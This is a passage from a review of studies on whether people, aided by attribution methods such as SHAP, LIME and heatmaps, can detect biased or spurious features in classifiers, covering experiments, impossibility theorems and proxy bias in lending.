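Sixt and colleagues chose this question after finding in pilot studies that people would call a model fit to deploy even when they knew it was biased. The law students in the bail study reacted very differently to race and gender. People's answers to a question about deployment depend both on whether they notice a bias and on whether they care about it.

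Of the 240 people in the main study, 192 remained after exclusions. The hit and false-alarm rates below are averages calculated from the published accuracy for each attribute. A hit means calling a relevant attribute relevant.

| Group | People kept out of 80 | Correct | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 71 | 80.8% | 79% | 17% |
| Counterfactual images | 62 | 84.5% | 91% | 25% |
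| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 37% | 75% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between counterfactual images and predictions alone (p = 0.44), but there was a trade-off. With counterfactual images, more people found the color bias (82% against 59%), and everyone identified the legs as relevant. However, more people also wrongly called the background relevant (21% against 4%). The images had changed the background slightly, about a tenth as much as they changed the animal's color. This change was mentioned by 21 people, 12 of whom concluded that the background mattered.

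People who saw concepts did worse than guessing on every attribute. Many expected the highlighting to cover a relevant feature completely and consistently, which it rarely did. Highlighting also can't show whether an animal's color or its shape matters, because both are in the same place. These problems explain why people were confused better than they explain a score as low as 32%. When people call irrelevant attributes relevant twice as often as relevant ones, either the explanation must be misleading them or something has gone wrong in recording the answers. Both possibilities are worth checking.

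The answer key is also debatable. Changing the shape of the blocks flipped the network's answer in 3.9% of cases, and changing how far the animal bends (part of its posture) flipped it in 3.6%. Sixt and colleagues count shape as relevant and posture as irrelevant because only shape shifts the network's output in a consistent direction. That rule is sensible, but under the output rule, which counts a feature as used if removing it changes the decision, the two are almost equally relevant, and a participant who said so would lose a point.

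Sixt and colleagues showed participants three short videos to make sure they understood the task, and dismissed anyone who failed a comprehension test twice. In the main study, they excluded and replaced 145 people for this and similar reasons. Two readers then checked the written justifications and removed another 48 people who had pasted the same answer repeatedly or badly misunderstood the instructions. Of these, 9 were in the predictions-only group, 18 in the counterfactual group and 21 in the concepts group. The researchers had announced this rule in advance, but a confusing explanation can produce answers that look like misunderstandings, so removing those people may make the explanation seem more helpful than it is.

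Catch trials are a less subjective check. A study of image explanations in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) included a test picture that was also among the training examples, which were still on the screen with their answers. People who get that one wrong probably aren't paying attention, whichever explanation they were given.

Color was the hardest attribute for people who saw only the predictions, even though the question named it. In a preliminary study with the same display, 49% got it right, compared with 86% for the legs. Many participants, in every group, expected each picture to fit the pattern. They saw blue animals of both kinds and decided that color couldn't matter, although the network was more likely to predict Peeky when the animal was blue. Those who thought in terms of tendencies handled the exceptions better.

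## Testing whether people find a feature that nobody has named

The glow test tells people which trait is forbidden, but outside a study, a reviewer often doesn't know which feature to look for. A hospital that buys a model to read X-rays has no list of the tags, rulers and scanner types that the model may have learned to rely on. Accuracy figures may not reveal the problem either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the data developers hold back for testing often contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, so a model that relies on it still scores well.

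Testing people on an unnamed feature is awkward because the question can't mention it. Researchers have asked people open questions, had them predict the model's answers, and asked whether they would deploy the model. These tasks measure different things, which probably explains part of the disagreement between the studies.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

For the wolf-and-husky demonstration in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier. Every wolf in its 20 training photographs stood in snow, and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

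Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course looked at ten predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. Then they saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the parts of each photograph that had contributed to the prediction, and answered the same questions again. Three people independently judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

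| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly everyone found the feature without anyone naming it, but this was an easy case. The classifier used only snow, which filled a good part of the picture, and the two mistakes had already led 12 students to suspect it. No group took a second look without explanations, so some of the 13 extra students might have suspected snow anyway. The study also didn't include a clean classifier, so we can't tell whether the students would have wrongly suspected one.

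Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a stricter version in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 242 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and no questions about snow. Participants studied five photographs with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs shown without explanations. They did this three times. The model misclassified half of the photographs, so someone who just named the animal would score about 50%. To do much better, participants had to work out that the background mattered.

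Six of the eight groups studied the examples with heatmaps, which color each part of a picture by its attribution, and each of these groups had a different attribution method. A seventh group had a placebo heatmap that marked eye-catching parts of the picture regardless of the model, and the last group had no heatmap.

| Heatmap | Correct after 5 examples | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
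| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| Gradient × input | 65.8% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Plain gradient | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

Over the three rounds, only the groups in the bottom three rows did significantly better than the group without heatmaps. Grad-CAM may have helped most because its maps are simple, since the least complex heatmaps tended to help most on these photographs. The placebo group did slightly worse than the group without heatmaps, so the gains don't come from people paying more attention just because they see a heatmap.

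This is decent evidence that some heatmaps help people find an unnamed feature. But none of the six methods helped on a harder task, in which people had to predict when a model would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which part of an image a model uses but not what it detects there, the same problem that highlighting had with the abstract animals. This matters much more when the model relies on a fox's ear than when it relies on snow. *Sparks of Explainability*, a thesis by one of the same researchers, similarly concludes that attribution maps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but not in complex ones.

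### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues chose less obvious features in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their models sorted hand X-rays into five stages of bone growth, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, and told ten dog breeds apart. The researchers planted a signal in the training images of a single class, such as the hands of children before puberty. The signal was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background.

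A model may ignore a planted signal, so they calculated a spurious score for every model. They took images that had no signal and that the model did not put in the planted class, added the signal, and measured how many moved into that class:

spurious score = images that move into the planted class / images tested

For example, if a model puts 200 untagged hands in classes other than pre-puberty, and calls 180 of them pre-puberty once they have a tag, its score is 0.9. This score is much like the output rule, except that the researchers add the feature instead of removing it and average over many images. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the signal. Models that scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals counted as clean. Models in between counted as neither, so the answer key has no borderline cases.

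They then compared heatmaps using a standard measure of how similar two images look. On their reading of it, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three comparisons:

- Known signal: a relying model's heatmap for an image with the signal, against an ideal heatmap that marks only the signal. High is good.
- Cause for concern: a relying model's heatmap against a clean model's, for images without the signal. If this is high, a reviewer who sees only such images has no reason to worry.
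- False alarm: a relying model's heatmap against a clean model's, for images with the signal. If this is high, a clean model can look guilty.

These are the values for the hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
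| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps mark the tag fairly well and the blur hardly at all. But they also mark the tag when the model ignores it, so a reviewer who sees the tag highlighted learns little about whether the model uses it. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the clean models' heatmaps with the ideal heatmap, which marks only the tag. With plain gradients, clean models scored 0.56 on the hands, compared with 0.65 for models that relied on the tag. On the dogs, the clean models scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71.

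Others have found the same weakness. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) found that some attribution methods were more likely than others to give weight to unimportant features. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes a study with watermarked images, concludes that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is.

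The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. For three of the methods, they show only weak similarity, so the relying and clean models produce different heatmaps for ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that a reviewer wouldn't notice anything. That seems right in practice, because a reviewer normally has one model and nothing to compare it with. But two clean models might also produce different heatmaps, and the values mean little unless we know how much those heatmaps differ.

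The paper tested two other kinds of explanation. In TCAV, a concept-based method, the reviewer supplies example images of a concept, and the software measures how strongly a class depends on it. TCAV exposed the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it missed the blur even then. When they supplied only the bones that a radiologist would check, TCAV gave similar results for models that relied on a forbidden feature and models that did not. Training-point ranking, the other kind, lists the training images that most affected the model's result for a given image. The list for a tagged X-ray contains many tagged X-rays, but the reviewer has to start from a tagged one.

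All three kinds work best for someone who already suspects the tag. If 2% of the X-rays have a tag, a reviewer who opens ten at random has only an 18% chance of opening one with a tag. The reviewer must also ask for the heatmap of the class that the tag points to.

### What a deployment rating measures

Adebayo and colleagues then gave the dog-breed models to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. The table shows the median ratings.

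| Explanation | Untold: clean model | Untold: relying model | Told: clean model | Told: relying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The paper concludes that participants who weren't told about the feature didn't conclusively reject the models that relied on it, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Participants who were told about it rejected those models only when they saw TCAV explanations. Their median was 2, compared with 4 for people without explanations.

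That conclusion depends on requiring outright rejection. Among participants who had not been warned, those with heatmaps or TCAV rated the relying model one point below the clean one, while those without explanations rated the two the same. So the explanations seem to have made some difference. With TCAV, the warning lowered both ratings by a point. It seems to have made people stricter with every model but no better at telling the bad from the good, which in signal detection theory is a change in criterion and not in sensitivity. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, and the ratings seem noisy, since the warned group without explanations even preferred the relying model.

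A deployment rating depends on whether people notice a bias and care about it, but also on how good the model otherwise seems and how cautious they are. Someone who spotted the tag and thought it harmless could give a 3, and so could someone who noticed nothing but disliked how the heatmaps looked. A yes-or-no question about the tag would distinguish these two people, but it would also tell them what to look for.

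Ratings avoid that problem, but there is no correct rating to score them against. A better design might ask people for a rating first and then ask them what the model relies on. The scorers would not know which model each person saw. Correll and colleagues did something similar when they coded people's written comments on the bar-exam model. They also checked the comments for signs that people had realized the explanations were incomplete.

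### Information that people can't see

When people miss a feature, either the explanation contains no sign of it or they fail to recognize the sign. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the person with a trained classifier. The classifier is given one explanation and predicts whether it came from a model that relies on the feature or one that doesn't. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and 0.5 means the classifier got no usable information from the explanations.

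For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on the signal and 100 clean models, all on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each.

| Explanation | dSprites shapes: square, stripe, noise | 3dshapes: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
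| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.80, 0.83, 0.72 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 |
| Training-point ranking | 0.89, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.87, 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.72, 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5. The most surprising result is for 3dshapes images that had no signal and came from a class that had no signal in training. Their heatmaps show nothing obvious to a person, but the classifier was right at least 98% of the time.

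Cardozo and colleagues also criticized the three similarity measures. They drew ideal heatmaps by hand for a simple task and compared them with heatmaps of pure noise. On the known-signal measure, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965, so a method that produced only noise would seem nearly perfect. Their own measure gave the ideal heatmaps 0.82 and the noise 0.51. This is a serious objection to comparing raw similarity values, at least on simple images like theirs.

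The paper is less successful as a reply to the main finding. The paper's title says that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, but the classifier was trained on 70 models that rely on the same signal it has to detect, so the signal isn't really unknown. A hospital reviewer has one model and no labeled examples. A fairer test would train the classifier on squares and stripes and check whether it can detect noise. The classifier may also be picking up side effects of training on altered images, which would be useful as a warning but wouldn't identify the feature at fault. The two papers are compatible, because the heatmaps contain information about the problem that people mostly can't see.

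### Planted shortcuts without participants

A team can check whether a heatmap marks the right place before involving any people, but it is hard to ensure that the model needs the planted feature. Even if a watermark appears on every photograph of one bird species, a model can still identify the species from the bird alone.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by shuffling the labels. They took photographs of two similar species, relabeled them at random, and then altered every image with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or shifting the colors. The bird no longer predicts the label, so no model can expect to beat 50% without using the alteration. They trained 100 models, and 70% of them reached a test accuracy of over 95%. For those models, nearly all of the attribution should fall in the region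 that the researchers can alter:

attribution share = total attribution inside the region / total attribution in the image

The best method, SHAP, put 69% of its attribution (ignoring signs) in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, where an even spread would have put 40%. No method reliably found fainter alterations, which are the ones a reviewer would need help finding. The methods also tended to mark a watermark better when it was present than when it was missing, so a reviewer may not learn that the model answered "no" because the watermark was missing.

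In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on text. They added made-up words to some of the training texts, such as film reviews, so that the words determined the label. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In the others, a word did so only if a second one was also present, or the label depended on the order of two words. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they tested it on texts where only the made-up words predicted the label. Models with the shortcut scored nearly 100%, and models trained on the original data scored 50%.

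They then used an attribution method to rank all the words in a text and checked how many of the shortcut words came top. They did this for BERT, a language model, and for an LSTM, an older type of network. The ranges cover three sets of texts.

| Attribution method | Model | One-word shortcuts found | Two-word shortcuts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | BERT | 99% | 87–100% |
| Size of the gradient | LSTM | 37–100% | 50–56% |
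| Gradient × input | BERT | 29–59% | 31–58% |
| Gradient × input | LSTM | 100% | 35–92% |
| LIME (3,000 variations of each text) | BERT | 98–100% | 59–88% |
| LIME (3,000 variations of each text) | LSTM | 100% | 66–85% |

No method in the table works well in every case. Someone who tested gradient × input only on an LSTM with one-word shortcuts would think it perfect, but would then miss most of the shortcuts in BERT. For a two-word shortcut, a score of 50% often means that the method found one word and missed the other. Real shortcuts can also have several words. Film-review classifiers learn to rely on phrases like "3 out of 10", and a person who sees only the "3" highlighted may not understand why.

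Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend a dry run before explaining the real model. In a dry run, researchers train a similar model that must use a known feature, then check that the explanation marks that feature. Any study with participants should do the same, because otherwise participants might miss the feature only because the software failed to mark it. However, a dry run tests only the features that researchers thought to plant.

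### From a few explanations to the whole model

Most explanations describe one decision, but the reviewer usually wants to know about the model as a whole. People generalize informally by looking at a handful of explanations, seeing a pattern and assuming it holds for the model's other decisions.

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, measured how badly this can go. They used SHAP to explain a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. In one review, "memorable" had an attribution of 0.48 and "for" had almost none. It's tempting to conclude that the model gives a lot of weight to strongly positive words and ignores filler words. They turned this into two rules and checked them against many more reviews:

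- Words more positive than "memorable" have an attribution of at least 0.48. This held 3.1% of the time.
- Filler words such as "the" and "of" have attributions between −0.05 and 0.05. This held 64% of the time.

To be right 90% of the time, the rule about positive words had to allow any value from −0.01 to 1, which made it almost uninformative. In simulations of several ways to draw rules from 1, 10 or 30 explanations, seeing more explanations helped less than one might hope. With ten, only one combination of rule and method held more than 80% of the time. Rules based on prior beliefs about how the model ought to work did poorly, which is a bad sign for reviewers who expect a model to be sensible. These results come from simulating how people generalize rather than observing them, but many readers would accept the rules.

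If the explanations are faithful, a single non-zero number beside a forbidden feature such as gender shows that the model used it in at least one decision. Zeros are weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it. If ten randomly chosen decisions all have a zero beside gender, the model could still be using gender in up to 26% of decisions (the 95% upper limit). After thirty zeros, the limit is still about 10%. When nobody has named the feature, the reviewer also doesn't know which feature's zeros to count.

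Choosing the examples carefully can help reviewers find an unnamed feature. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a procedure called submodular pick, which selects a small set of explanations that together cover as many of the important features as possible. At each step, it adds the explanation that most increases the total importance of the features covered, so the reviewer doesn't keep seeing the same few features.

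"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME explanations by asking people to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. One classifier relied on features such as email headers and authors' names. It scored 94.0% on the original test data but only 57.3% on religious and atheist websites. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% and 69.0%, so anyone going by the original test score would pick the wrong one. Participants, 100 per condition, saw explanations for a few documents, with at most six words highlighted in each, and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, and they did much better when submodular pick had selected the documents than when the documents were selected at random.

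This is encouraging, because nobody told them to look for headers or names. But they were comparing two classifiers and knew that one was better, which is easier than judging a single model. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah found that rules drawn from submodular pick's selections generally held less often than rules drawn from random ones, because submodular pick shows too few common words. So a varied selection is better for finding suspicious features, and a random sample is better for estimating how often the model uses a feature.

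Newer tools do some of the generalizing for the reviewer. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) cut out the pieces of sound that explain a classifier's decisions. Audio-language models describe these pieces in words, and a language model picks out the descriptions that recur. A person then checks the list. In one case, the list showed that a classifier was using laughter to detect applause.

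Once people suspect that a model relies on a cue, they can test this by counting. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, uses cases where the cue is present but the correct label is not the one it suggests. For the wolf classifier, these would be huskies in snow. If the model gives the suggested label significantly more often in these cases than when the cue is absent, the cue stays on the list for closer testing. This replaces an impression from ten heatmaps with a rate over the whole dataset. People still have to judge whether laughter is a legitimate sign of applause, which software can't easily do.

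## When the explanation is wrong about the feature

A person can read an explanation correctly and still give the wrong answer if the explanation is wrong about the forbidden feature. It may show a zero beside a feature that the model uses, so the reviewer approves a decision that breaks the rule. It may also highlight a feature that doesn't affect the decision, so the reviewer reports a violation where there is none. Both errors can result from how an attribution method defines its numbers, even if the software has no bugs.

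### A zero beside a feature that matters

SHAP starts from the model's average output and fills in the applicant's real values one feature at a time. The attribution for gender is the change in output when SHAP fills in gender, averaged over every possible order of the features, and this averaging can hide an effect.

Suppose a lender's model takes 1 point from women who own their homes and gives 3 extra points to women who rent. Half of the applicants are women, half own their homes, and the two traits are unrelated, so the average adjustment is 0.5 points. A woman who owns her home applies:

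- If the software fills in gender first, the average goes from 0.5 to 1, a rise of 0.5.
- If it fills in home ownership first, the average drops to −0.5. Filling in gender then takes it to −1, a fall of 0.5.

The two movements cancel, and the attribution for gender is 0. But a male homeowner with the same finances would score a point more.

A second explanation might reveal the problem here, because a woman who rents gets +1 beside gender. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes a model for which more explanations wouldn't help. The data points lie on a ring and the output depends on both features, but SHAP gives one feature a zero at every data point. SHAP mixes the values of the two features freely, which creates points off the ring that never occur in the data, and the model's outputs at those points cancel the feature's effect. The example shows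 that a feature with zeros throughout the data isn't necessarily safe to ignore, though it is contrived and doesn't show how often trained models behave like this.

### Proxies

A zero can also be correct and still leave the reviewer with the wrong idea. Suppose the lender from the first section stops using gender and starts using career breaks:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt − 0 × woman − 2 × career break

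If 60% of women and 10% of men have had a career break, women lose 1.2 points on average and men lose 0.2, a gap of 1 point. The old formula deducted the same amount from every woman's score. Applicants with an income of $50,000 and debts of $30,000 score 1 if they have had no break and are approved, but score −1 if they have had one and are refused. The lender therefore refuses 60% of the women with these finances and 10% of the men.

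Changing the gender of any of the refused women would change nothing, so the answer key lists gender as "not used" under all three rules. Its attribution should also be zero. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes a standard axiom for attribution methods, which requires zero attribution for any input the function doesn't depend on.

Some versions of SHAP break this axiom because they estimate missing values from similar applicants, and women are more likely than men to have had a career break. Suppose half the applicants are women. If the software adds a refused woman's gender before her career break, the average deduction rises from 0.7 to 1.2 points, so gender contributes −0.5. If it adds the career break first, gender contributes nothing. Her attribution for gender is the average of the two, −0.25. This wrongly suggests that the model used the gender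 column, but it is a useful warning for a reviewer worried about proxies.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people notice bias that works through a proxy. They recruited 369 people on Prolific and kept 350. Participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with a model's prediction to help them. The loans came from a real lending website, but the researchers invented each applicant's gender and tied it to repayment, so that women paid late more often. One version of the model used gender. The other used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Of these two features, participants saw only the one their model used.

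Each participant judged ten applications, five of them from women. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men, so its parity (the women's rate divided by the men's) was 0.67. In three of the six conditions, participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had influenced the prediction. Fairness first came up in a survey after the tenth application, where participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the system was fair across genders.

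The researchers then told everyone that the model's parity was below 0.8, which American guidelines treat as a sign of discrimination. Some participants in the university version also saw a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women. The others got only a general warning about proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applications.

The table shows estimated changes in the fairness rating and in the parity of people's own decisions. A lower rating means people noticed more unfairness. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

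| What changed | Gender: rating | Gender: parity | University: rating | University: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added explanations | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Disclosed the bias, no explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Disclosed the bias and the correlation, no explanations | | | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Disclosed the bias, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
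| Disclosed the bias and the correlation, with explanations | | | −0.66* | +0.16* |

The explanations helped participants notice the bias when the chart had a bar for gender, but not when it had a bar for university. One participant judging an applicant from a women's college wrote, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." That participant had read the chart correctly but took the university bar to reflect the college's quality rather than the applicant's gender.

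Telling people about the correlation helped them recognize the unfairness. It is hard to tell how much it helped, because everyone judged the second set of applications with some disclosure, and the survey had already raised the subject of fairness. The difference between the two disclosures is a better guide than the full change in the rating. The university chart lowered the rating by only about 0.2 points more than the general warning did. People who got only the general warning had to rely on what they already knew. One of them wrote, "I *think* Bryn Mawr College is an all-women's college."

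Noticing the bias didn't make people's decisions fairer. Explanations lowered the share of women whom participants expected to repay by 13 percentage points in the gender version and 7 in the university version. Disclosure offset this drop, but people who had both explanations and disclosure ended up with about the same parity as people who had neither. Goyal and colleagues suspect that explanations help people rationalize the model's predictions. The task may also have contributed, because participants had to predict who would repay. Women in these data did pay late more often, so someone who had spotted the bias could still have a reason to follow the model. Parity is therefore a poor measure of whether people detected the feature.

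### The impossibility theorems

The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues, introduced in the section on building the model, give a worst-case answer to how often attributions from SHAP and similar methods must be wrong about a feature. A small example shows how two models that respond differently to a feature can get the same attribution.

Two hypothetical models each have a single input, the applicant's age, rescaled so that applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One applicant has a rescaled age of 0.5.

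- Model A returns 1 for ages between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0 otherwise.
- Model B returns 10 × age − 4 for ages between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0 otherwise.

Models A and B both return 1 for this applicant, and both average 0.2 over all applicants. SHAP attributes the difference of 0.8 to age in both cases. But if the applicant were 0.05 older, Model A's output wouldn't change, while Model B's would rise by 0.5.

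The formal version treats the reader of the explanation as a statistical test. Let f be the model, x the case and j the feature. There are two hypotheses:

- No response: f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that differs from x only in feature j, and by at most δ.
- Response: for at least one such x′, the output differs by ε or more.

The reader sees the attributions and picks one of the hypotheses, by any rule at all. Specificity is the chance of correctly picking "no response", and sensitivity is the chance of correctly picking "response", each taken for the least favorable model. The theorem is

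specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already gives a sensitivity of ½ and a specificity of ½, which add up to 1. In signal detection terms, the guaranteed hit rate can't exceed the worst false-alarm rate.

The result requires an attribution method that is complete, as SHAP is, and linear, so that a sum of two models gets the sum of their attributions. The possible models must include functions that bend sharply enough, as ordinary neural networks can. The window of size δ must also be narrower than the spread of the reference cases. The window matters because, as models A and B show, a model can do anything outside it, and what it does there changes the average and therefore the attribution.

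Identifying a spurious feature is a special case in which the same pair of hypotheses applies to a group of features. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on a watermark is asking whether changing the watermark's pixels changes the output.

Attributions can still be informative despite the theorem. The 0.8 in the example correctly compares this applicant with the average one, and Model A's output would change if the applicant's age rose to 0.7, although the 0.8 doesn't show whether small changes would affect the output. The theorem in this form applies to inputs that vary by degrees, like a pixel's brightness, and not to gender recorded as 0 or 1. But the homeowner example shows that SHAP can fail on gender too, for a related reason. The theorem describes a worst case, which may not be typical, though SHAP scored close to chance in nearly all of the accompanying experiments.

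Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that people state exactly what they want to know and then query the model repeatedly. The section on building the model lists the resources this requires.

### Explanations that escape the result

This problem doesn't arise for linear models, because one set of weights describes them everywhere. It also doesn't arise for the gradient, the slope of the output at the case being explained, if the question is only about vanishingly small changes. At 0.5 the gradient is 0 for Model A and 10 for Model B. But a model can be flat at exactly 0.5 and steep just to either side, and then the gradient doesn't show that the output responds to the feature.

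Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask more broadly whether explaining one decision tells the reader anything reliable about how the model treats other cases. The reader knows the type of model, for example a decision tree, and its output for one case. Many trees fit that output, and an explanation rules some of them out. The paper counts the explanation as informative only if this reduces the number of possible combinations of outputs on a random sample of other cases.

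| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | one with small gradients and little curvature |
| Counterfactual | any differentiable function | one whose output can't change faster than a known rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a shallow decision tree |
| Anchor | a decision tree of any depth | a shallow decision tree |

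The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more doesn't solve the problem. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest one would show that every closer input keeps the original output, but the search software used in practice doesn't offer that guarantee.

Günther and colleagues suggest supplying extra facts along with the explanation, such as a limit on how fast the output can change. A compliance employee could reasonably ask a vendor for this, but none of these theorems involve people, so they don't show whether the employee could use the answer.

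### Highlights on features that don't matter

Both theories are about what an explanation could conceal. *Feature salience* measured how often common methods highlight a feature for reasons that have little to do with the model. The researchers trained neural networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs, in three versions:

- a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so that it helped predict the answer
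- a watermark on half of each, so that it didn't help
- no watermarks

Networks trained on the first version did rely on the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92, but only 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the second version scored about 0.89 whether or not the test photographs had watermarks.

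The researchers then compared the average attribution in the watermark's area with the average over the whole photograph. For all five attribution methods, the ratio was around 2 when the test photograph had a watermark and around 1 when it didn't, whichever version the network had trained on. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while its usefulness in training explained only 2% to 3%.

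In another experiment, they stored the same photographs with dark pixels as high numbers and bright ones as low numbers, then trained new networks. The networks were about as accurate as before, but two of the methods now gave the area less importance with a watermark than without one. Some attribution methods multiply by the pixel's value, or by its distance from a reference value, so a bright mark in the original encoding gets a high importance score partly because it is bright.

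These results count against treating a highlighted hospital tag as proof that a model relied on it, and they fit Adebayo and colleagues' finding that heatmaps of clean models mark the tag too. But the study compares the attributions with what the network could have learned, and doesn't check whether removing the watermark from an individual photograph changes the output. Networks that had never seen a watermark scored 0.90 on clean photographs and 0.87 when half had one, so the mark affected them to some extent, and highlighting it wasn't entirely wrong. The second version gives better evidence of false alarms. All the networks had the same standard design, and the researchers ran each method with its default settings.

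An explanation may also highlight a feature that the model uses to correct another feature. Suppose a questionnaire about money management gives women 2 points too few, for reasons unrelated to repayment, and a lender's model adds the 2 points back. Gender then has a weight of 2, although it doesn't predict who repays. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that give importance to suppressors.

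Gender is not a spurious shortcut here, but in a forbidden-feature task with the weight rule, the correct answer is still "used", because the model takes gender into account. *Feature salience* argues that using race or sex only to remove their influence may be legally and ethically desirable. Regulation B is worded so broadly that a lender would want legal advice before relying on that argument.

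### Explanations that omit the feature

A provider can give an explanation that omits a feature its model uses. The bail study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, described in the first section, measured how such omissions affect trust. Of its 47 law students, 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and the rest reported at least some familiarity. The table adds the result for a third explanation, which left out all four features the students had singled out.

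| What the student saw | Would trust the model enough to deploy it |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 9.1% |
| Race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| None of these four features | 70% |
| Past jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

Leaving out race and gender accounts for most of the difference. The reassuring features may have added a little, but with about ten students per group, the gap between 70% and 88% is only one or two people. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but it evidently didn't make the students suspicious enough.

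An ordinary fidelity check wouldn't have helped them spot the misleading explanations either, because all three explanations matched the model's answers in 97.3% to 98.9% of test cases.

Six students who hadn't taken part in this test could explore several explanations of the same model and ask how it treated defendants of different races or genders. Only one of the six trusted the model. That is promising, but one in six is compatible with a true rate of trust anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

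### Checks to add

The most reliable check is to change the forbidden input and run the model again. A reviewer who can't do this could ask the provider to show, with each decision, what the model outputs when the gender is switched. This second output would have caught the homeowner's false zero. The reviewer still has to trust the provider to report it correctly, but an auditor with access to the model can verify it more easily than an attribution because it has only one correct value.

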